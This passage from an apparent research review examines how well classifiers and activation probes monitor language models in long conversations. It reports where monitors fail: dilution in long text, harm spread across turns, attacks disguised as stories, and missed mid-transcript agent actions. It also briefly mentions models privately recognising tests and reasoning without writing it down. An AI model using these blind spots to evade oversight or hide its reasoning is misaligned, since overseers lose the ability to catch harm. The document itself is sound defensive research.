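The failure rate roughly halved, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally robust and the 15 failures fell at random across all the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about 25% of the time. A later system, which first ran an exchange classifier that needs little compute, then a stronger one only on flagged conversations, had five serious failures in 569,000 queries. Together, the two exchange systems had seven failures in 795,000 queries, and the chance of a result this favourable falls to about 8%. But the later test used newer classifiers and replaced four of the eight questions. One tester may also find several related methods, so the failures may not be independent.

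The old and new systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. The old system checked replies with a smaller model, so some of the improvement may come from using a larger one. Running the same classifier with and without the conversation would isolate the effect of context.

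The results support giving classifiers the conversation as well as the reply, and doing so requires no access to internal states. Because the testers were deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, the results don't show how often a model that has drifted in a long conversation produces such replies.

### Harm spread over many acceptable replies

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time might pass every reply in a conversation that is harmful as a whole. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which studies delusion-related language, warns that individually benign replies can reinforce a user's beliefs over time. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes real conversations in which what seemed to begin as role-play or fiction gradually became sincere delusional belief.

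Spreading a harmful goal over several turns can also make models more compliant. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested three models on 132 harmful scenarios, presenting each goal either in a single request or through a simulated user who pursued it step by step. With the step-by-step user, the harm score rose from 9.9% to 86.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.8% to 42.4% for Qwen3 4B and from 0% to 14.4% for GPT-5 mini. These scores don't show that each reply would look acceptable by itself. Guo and colleagues also trained a monitor that reads the whole conversation and can advise the model to ask about the user's purpose, redirect the conversation or refuse. It reduced harm significantly while keeping unnecessary refusals low.

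In the delusion-related cases, the user may have no harmful aim for a classifier to detect. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and Mai, 2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The models showed substantially more behaviours linked to promoting delusions when the input included more of the earlier messages. Because many of the histories come from the same person, they amount to far fewer than 589 independent cases.

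A text classifier can detect a gradual pattern if it counts behaviours across a conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes flagging eight specific behaviours in each reply and adding up the flags. The behaviours include claiming to have emotions and presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships. One instance may be harmless, but repeated instances can indicate a problem.

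Suppose such a behaviour appears in 5% of replies in ordinary conversations and 20% of replies after a shift. A single flag would be weak evidence of a shift. But if the replies were independent, five or more flags in 40 replies would appear in about 92% of the shifted conversations and 5% of the ordinary ones.

Flags on successive turns probably aren't independent. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their detectors to the DelusionEval conversations, flagged behaviours continued from one turn to the next far more often than they would if turns were independent. Such runs would also occur in some ordinary conversations, so more than 5% of ordinary conversations might reach five flags. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the best detector found 76% of the instances that a human annotator had marked, and 86% of its flags were correct. Even so, it read only the replies, so detecting this kind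 of build-up doesn't necessarily require internal measurements.

### A higher chance of harm that has not yet shown

A conversation can raise the chance that a model gives a harmful reply, even if the reply it happens to give is fine. A classifier can correctly pass that reply and still miss the increased risk.

Suppose a shift raises the share of harmful replies from 0.1% to 1% and changes nothing else that a classifier could use. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.009, so Xu's limit on the accuracy of a monitor that reads one reply is 50.45%. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the shift has occurred should lower that probability only to 49.8% after seeing a harmless reply.

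Resampling provides more information. Researchers keep the conversation fixed and have the model answer the same message many times, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens. If p is the probability of a harmful reply, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Replies sampled | At least one harmful reply if p = 0.1% | At least one harmful reply if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
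| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

If none of 300 replies is harmful, that is good evidence against the shift. Finding at least one harmful reply is weaker evidence for the shift, because that also happens about a quarter of the time without it. With 1,000 replies, counting the harmful ones is better than checking whether there are any, because four or more would appear about 99% of the time with the shift and about 2% without it.

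These figures assume a perfect classifier. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one flag in 300 becomes 96% with the shift and 45% without it. For rare harms, people may need to check the flagged replies.

Xu proves that detecting a difference of size ε can take on the order of 1/ε² replays, or roughly 12,000 for a difference of 0.009. The proof uses outcomes with probabilities near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Rare outcomes vary less, so a few hundred replies can be informative about them.

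Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They found that many queries had small but non-zero probabilities of producing harmful output, including queries that the model usually refused. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the network, but the result may not match the overall probability of a harmful reply.

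Researchers have used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They tested single queries, but the same measurement could be made for a question at the end of a long conversation and compared with the result for that question in an empty chat.

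Salmani and Lewis sampled repeatedly within conversations. In their shorter experiment, the model gave two replies at each turn and the simulated user gave two responses to each reply, which produced 2,048 paths by the sixth reply. They therefore measured a rate of safe replies rather than the outcome of one conversation. But replies at the same depth followed different histories, so the rate is an average over many conversations and not the risk at one fixed point.

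A developer with many users may notice such a rise without resampling. If the model gives 100,000 replies in similar situations, an increase in the harmful share from 0.1% to 1% would raise the number of harmful replies from about 100 to about 1,000. An output classifier could still block many of these as they appear, even though it could not have detected the shift from an earlier, harmless reply.

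### Classifiers that struggle with long text

Giving a classifier the whole conversation helps it interpret a reply, but the extra text can also make it miss harmful passages. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this effect by placing short harmful passages in longer harmless texts. It tested 15 classifier configurations, counting two models twice because each had a strict and a loose setting. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful passages detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts correctly passed hardly changed.

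The table shows how detection depended on the surrounding text. The rows for chats and code are averages over six classifiers, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two rows.

| Text around the harmful passage | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 76% | 25% |
| Further copies of the same passage | 85% | 68% |
| Real chats with an AI model | 69% | 27% |
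| Computer code | 84% | 49% |

Detection fell much less when the harmful passage was repeated, which kept the text long without diluting the harm, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. With real chats, detection was down to 44% at about 2,000 words, well before the maximum length. In six classifiers, the deciding token's attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text grew.

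Splitting a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagging it if any piece looks harmful recovered much of the loss. With real chats as the surrounding text, the average F1 score rose from 47 to 71. F1 combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of flags that are correct. However, splitting a conversation can separate a reply from the message that makes it harmful, which is the problem exchange classifiers address. A classifier might need to check both short pieces and the full conversation.

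These results also affect how to read Salmani and Lewis's experiment, because their judge, Llama Guard 4, was one of the classifiers tested. Its detection rate fell from 56% to 7% in the longest texts. If it missed more harm as the conversations grew, the true decline in safe replies would be steeper than the measured one. Salmani and Lewis also suggest that an increasingly adversarial conversation may influence how the judge scores replies. If this made the judge more likely to label replies unsafe, the measured decline would be too steep.

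Larger models have the same weakness. *Classifier context rot*, a post about research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original, shorter transcripts. They were worst at detecting actions in the middle of a transcript. More reasoning usually helped, as did checking the transcript at several points as it grew. Regular reminders helped them catch obvious actions, but not subtle ones with long harmless stretches before and after.

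*Paranoid Monitors* reports the opposite error on a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold that catches most malicious runs would also flag most harmless ones. Both studies used agent transcripts, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary chats.

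### Matching replies to test for a hidden shift

In all four situations, more text, more samples or a better classifier could reveal the problem. The claim of a hidden shift is stronger: two conversations would have to produce replies that look alike while the model's internal state makes it behave differently later, in a way that even a good reader of the full conversations would fail to predict. A researcher with an open model could test this as follows:

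1. Ask the same question at the end of many conversations and record the internal state at the last token before each reply.
2. Select pairs in which one conversation has shifted the state along a chosen direction and the other has not, but whose replies no text classifier can tell apart. The strictest version would use only identical replies.
3. Continue both conversations with the same new messages, resample the model's replies, and measure how often the behaviour of interest appears.
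4. Train one predictor of that later behaviour on the internal states and another on the full transcripts, then compare them on new conversations.

If the internal states predict later behaviour better than the transcripts do, that text classifier is missing the shift. If the transcripts predict it equally well, the shift can be detected from the whole conversation, though not from the replies alone, and a better exchange classifier might be enough. If neither predicts it, the test provides no evidence that the shift matters for that behaviour.

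The comparison is informative only if the transcript predictor is strong. A reader with a copy of the model and enough computing power could always match the state-based predictor by recomputing the states from the text. A useful control would run the same transcripts through a different model and train a third predictor on that model's activations. If the third predictor did as well as the state-based one, the original model's state would add nothing beyond a good reading of the text.

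The test would also require the model to write 120,000 replies if it used 200 pairs of conversations and 300 continuations per conversation. Starting with a common behaviour, such as giving way when a user wrongly corrects the model, would require fewer samples than starting with serious harm.

Language models can miss differences between replies that are meant to match. Two leading models approved all 40 topics in an early version of Xu's benchmark as impossible to judge from a single transcript. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could usually have guessed correctly without understanding the task. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. Researchers should therefore check matched replies with trained classifiers and simple statistics, as well as asking a language model whether they look alike.

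None of the studies described so far has run the whole test. Xu's experiment on sycophancy comes closest. It compared an assistant that always gives the true answer with one that always agrees with the user, keeping only the cases in which both gave the same answer, so their transcripts were identical. Seven language models scored 49.6% at telling the two assistants apart when they saw only one transcript. When they also saw a second run with the user's opinion reversed, and had a rule for comparing the two runs, they averaged 83.9%, with individual models ranging from 50% to 100%.

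Xu's experiment suggests another baseline for the matched-reply test. When a probe detects a hidden shift, researchers should compare it with rerunning the model on a slightly different message, because the replies may then show the same difference. The experiment did not measure internal states, and its assistants followed fixed rules instead of changing during a conversation.

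## Using internal activations as monitors in long conversations

A company that runs a model can record its activations, so it could look for a shift in its internal state before the model replies. Most such monitors are probes, though, and a probe that works on single questions may fail in a long conversation, as many text classifiers do.

### Forecasting the reply

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed directions in a model's internal state for character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Each direction was the difference between the model's average state when it answered questions under instructions to show the trait and its average state under instructions to avoid it. They then took the state at the last token of new prompts, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto these directions. The projections correlated at 0.75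 to 0.83 with how strongly the replies showed the trait, so they accounted for 56% to 69% of the variation.

Much of that variation came from prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait, and the correlations were weaker among prompts of the same type. Someone who read the prompts could have made many of the same forecasts. The state before a reply contains information about the reply, but these correlations don't show that a probe would detect subtle drift that a reader would miss.

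Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tried to predict whether seven models that reason in writing would end with a harmful answer. Their probes used internal states only from the prompt and reasoning tokens. Probes that used just the last of these tokens had an average AUROC of 0.72. Combining information from many tokens raised the average to 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.925 with max pooling.

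Readings at single tokens were noisy, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the gap also comes from the training data, because the averages cover four kinds and only one consisted of the models' own reasoning and answers. With that kind, the last token reached 0.855 and the maximum 0.960, so single-token readings seem to degrade more when the training texts differ from the texts being tested.

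Three language models that judged the written reasoning averaged 0.77 to 0.82 on the same task. This comparison between states and text favours the probes, because they had learned from labelled examples and also covered the prompt. The probes did much worse when the text was misleading. In 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. At a threshold with 5% false alarms, the probes caught only about 40% of these cases.

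Forecasts of wrong math answers were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, whereas forecasts of harm improved gradually. The early signal may partly reflect how hard the question is, which a model could represent before making any mistake.

The study did not test multi-turn conversations, but it shows how easily a probe can fail on new data. One probe for Gemma 4 12B scored 0.86 on test prompts from the same collection as its training data but 0.31 on another collection, where it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. A second classifier, which used how the probe's score changed over the course of the text, scored 0.80 on the new collection without being trained on it.

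### Why probes miss harm in long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the states of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a middle layer to score each token, then combine the scores. Probes trained on short prompts failed on prompts of up to a million tokens.

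Suppose a monitor scores each token and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. A harmful request contains ten tokens that each score +8, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (80 − 10) / 20 = 3.5, so the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (80 − 9,990) / 10,000, or about −0.99, and the monitor misses the request. A monitor that used the maximum score with the same threshold would catch the request in both prompts, because the maximum is +8 in each.

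Weighting the tokens by importance delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, ten harmful tokens have 91% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Using the maximum token score has the opposite weakness, because a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000.

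Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their selected probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

score = max over windows of [Σ (weight × token score) / Σ weight]

In the example, with equal weights, a stray token scoring +5 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.4, so it raises no alarm. The ten harmful tokens still average +8.

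The table shows error rates for several versions and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. The researchers made the long attacks by adding harmful requests to large amounts of code.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn chats flagged |
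|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Weighted average | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Maximum | 8% | 0% | 3% | 44% | 70% |
| Best ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1.3% | 29% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |

The averages miss nearly all long attacks, and the maximum flags almost half of the long harmless prompts. The ten-token window avoids both problems, although it was trained only on short prompts and conversations. Some of the percentages are based on few cases. For example, the rates for harmless multi-turn chats are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contained 61 conversations.

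A single summary score can hide these failures. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. By that measure, the plain average has an error of only 6.18%, even though it misses 99% of long attacks. The data they used to set the thresholds also contained no long prompts, so a developer who followed the same procedure without separately testing on long prompts would not have noticed the problem.

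Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The states for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests programs, found another probe that handled long inputs after training only on shorter ones. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

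Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. They combined the two in a cascade that passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

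Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read only the input, so they detect harmful requests, not changes in the model's behavior. Unlike an exchange classifier, they can't judge a reply in the context of the conversation. When a language model rewrote the attacks as stories to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

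### Dilution and a changed direction

Better pooling corrects dilution because the harmful tokens still have high scores, even when averaging hides them. The Gemini results support this for long inputs. A probe trained on short prompts could find a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and rarely flagged the code itself, so its direction must still have distinguished the two.

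A conversation may also change what a direction measures, and pooling can't correct that. Suppose after a conversation the ten harmful tokens score −3 instead of +8, while the others still score −1. The average, the maximum and the best window are then all negative. The probes for unanswerable questions failed this way when Kamiński and colleagues moved them from single questions to conversations. New probes worked well but used a different direction. The reversed factuality readings in Gemma may be another example. Activation capping also relies on a fixed direction, so it could push the state the wrong way if the direction's meaning changed.

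A researcher can distinguish the two failures by placing the same passage at several points in a conversation and comparing the probe's scores on that passage's tokens without pooling them. If the token scores stay high while the pooled score falls, the cause is dilution. If the token scores fall or change sign, the probe's direction no longer works at those points, and the probe needs training examples from similar conversations.

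The multi-turn results for Gemini suggest that dilution isn't the only problem. The probe with a ten-token window missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short ones, even though the training data included multi-turn conversations. The weighted-average probe still missed 29% of these attacks when its training included long prompts. The direction the probes use may have detected harm less well in these conversations, or the harm may have been so spread out that no ten tokens expressed it clearly. The published error rates don't show which explanation is right, but scores for individual tokens might.

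### What feature dictionaries assume about context

A developer can train a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe for one chosen property. This network learns a large set of directions, called features, and reconstructs each internal state from a small number of them. A monitor could then track the features that seem to represent flattery or deception.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the usual training objective for these dictionaries treats each token separately. If z₁ to z_T are the feature values at tokens 1 to T, the objective implicitly assumes

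P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

with the same distribution at every token. In other words, the features active at one token don't depend on the features before it, and the number of features a state needs stays about the same throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that neither assumption held in the two language models they examined. The states varied along more dimensions at later positions. Combining the states of the previous 500 tokens reproduced up to 80% of the variance in a token's state. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 random vectors would reproduce about 22% of the variance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size used by Gemma 2 2B. The rest suggests that much of a state carries over from the context.

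When a state needs more features than the dictionary is allowed to use, very similar states can provably receive different sets of features. If a monitor tracks a single feature, that feature might therefore disappear late in a conversation even though the state has hardly changed.

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues divide each state into two parts:

state = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

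The method separates a predictable part of the model's internal state from a new part, and assumes independence only for the new part. In Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed states about as well as standard dictionaries did. To see what each method captured, the researchers split the model's activations into components that change slowly over a text and components that change quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow components. Standard dictionaries had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.37 to the slow components and 0.54 to the fast ones.

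If persona drift is a slow change, standard dictionaries could miss much of it. Lubana and colleagues mainly tested stories, ambiguous sentences and artificial sequences, and did not show that a feature's meaning reverses in a long conversation. Their results are still a reason to check a feature in long contexts before using it as a monitor.

### Deciding when an agent should reason more

Some monitors avoid fixed directions altogether and measure the shape of the state's path. In *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers recorded the state at the last token of each user message, before the model replied. They computed what they call temporal curvature, the cosine of the angle between two successive moves:

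κ = (v_t · v_(t−1)) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t−1)‖), where v_t = state at turn t − state at turn t−1

A value of 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and −1 means it reverses direction completely. Across six combinations of task and model, the average was 0.030 to 0.148 lower in failed episodes than in successful ones. Liang and colleagues interpret this as more frequent reversals.

κ can be negative even if the model doesn't change course. If the state at each turn depends only on the latest message, and the messages are unrelated, a state that happens to lie far to the right produces a move to the right followed by a move back. In a space with many dimensions, κ then averages about −0.5. If the state instead keeps a fraction c of its previous value, as in the earlier equation for persistence, κ averages about −(1 − c) / 2. This is −0.25 when c is 0.5, and 0 when c is 1 and all effects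 accumulate. The state may therefore have retained less of the earlier conversation in failed episodes.

The researchers used the signal to decide when an agent should write out its reasoning before acting. They tested two Qwen3 models on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated retail and airline customers. The agents always reasoned on the first two turns, because κ needs three states, and after that only when κ fell below a threshold. A second version used the trend in how widely the states had spread. These are the averages over the four combinations of model and domain:

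| When the agent reasons | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| First two turns, then when the spread signal fires | 38.1% | 94,800 |
| First two turns, then when curvature fires | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| Turns chosen by a trained classifier | 39.7% | 96,400 |

Liang and colleagues report a rise from 24.1% to 39.6% with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% uses the better of the two geometric signals in each combination, and the 24.1% comes from an agent that never reasons. Reasoning on only the first two turns accounts for more than 10 of the 15.5 percentage points gained. With curvature alone, the state readings add about 4.5 points, which is useful but much less than the full 15.5.

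It is also unclear whether the triggers work by detecting imminent failure. The spread signal triggers reasoning when it exceeds a threshold, but successful episodes had higher values, so it should trigger reasoning more often when things are going well, yet it still improved the results. Comparing it with reasoning equally often at randomly chosen turns would show how much the timing matters. The researchers also chose different curvature thresholds for different combinations, partly by comparing results on the benchmark itself, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

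### Showing users how a chatbot drifts

A monitor could also inform the user instead of controlling the model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a chat interface that shows readings for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They computed the trait directions for Llama 3.1 8B in much the same way as persona vectors, using five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions per trait. After each user message, the interface projects the model's internal state at the message's last token onto the six directions and updates a chart before the model replies. It also shows how a chosen trait has changed over the conversation and, after every turn, highlights the trait that changed most since the previous turn, along with the user message that triggered the change.

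In a randomised study with 246 participants, 81 saw no readings, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw the updating version. After chatting for ten minutes, they rated the chatbot on each trait. The charts reduced the error in these ratings (standardised effect −0.36), and the updating version reduced it more than the fixed one did (−0.32). If errors are normally distributed, an effect of 0.36 means that a random participant with a chart has about a 60% chance of making a smaller error than one without. The charts also reduced participants' overconfidence in their ability to predict the chatbot.

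Karny and colleagues measured error by comparing each participant's ratings with the trait readings from the activations, averaged over the conversation. Participants with the updating chart had seen those same readings. If the chart showed low toxicity while the chatbot was insulting the user, a participant who trusted the chart would score better than one who noticed the insults. The study therefore shows that people can read and remember the display, but not that they judged the chatbot's conduct more accurately.

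The validation only partly shows whether the readings track the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers wrote instructions asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 10 and found that the readings explained at least 90% of the variation in the requested level. They did not compare the readings with the traits shown in the replies. In simulated conversations, messages written to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy reading by only 0.06 to 0.14, while those written to provoke empathy raised the empathy reading by 0.66 to 0.69. The chatbot may not have become much more sycophantic, or the sycophancy direction may have failed to detect the change. Human ratings of the replies could distinguish these possibilities and would also provide an independent standard for checking the participants' judgements.

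### Translating activations into text

A probe or trait display shows only the properties that its designers chose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't need such a list. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error, which can be written as

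error = ‖activation − reconstruction from the description‖²

The verbalizer learns to include important information because leaving it out makes the activation harder to recover from the description. During training on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative and could, for example, reveal a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods.

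The training objective doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. A description could contain a false statement and still help the reconstructor, and the two models could in principle come to use words in ways a human reader would misunderstand. As with a probe, a correct description doesn't show that the monitored model uses the information, and it may only repeat what the user wrote.

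In long conversations, the verbalizer may have an advantage over a probe because it is a full language model rather than a single direction. It could learn that the same direction means different things in different contexts, but only if its training included such contexts. Dilution remains a problem because each description covers one activation, and a long conversation contains many thousands. A monitor still needs a rule for choosing which tokens to describe and for combining the descriptions.

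Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

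Even a fairly accurate monitor can be a poor main safeguard when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct. It could still select conversations for a slower check, as the Gemini probes do in their cascade. If it blocked replies by itself, however, most of the blocked replies would be harmless.
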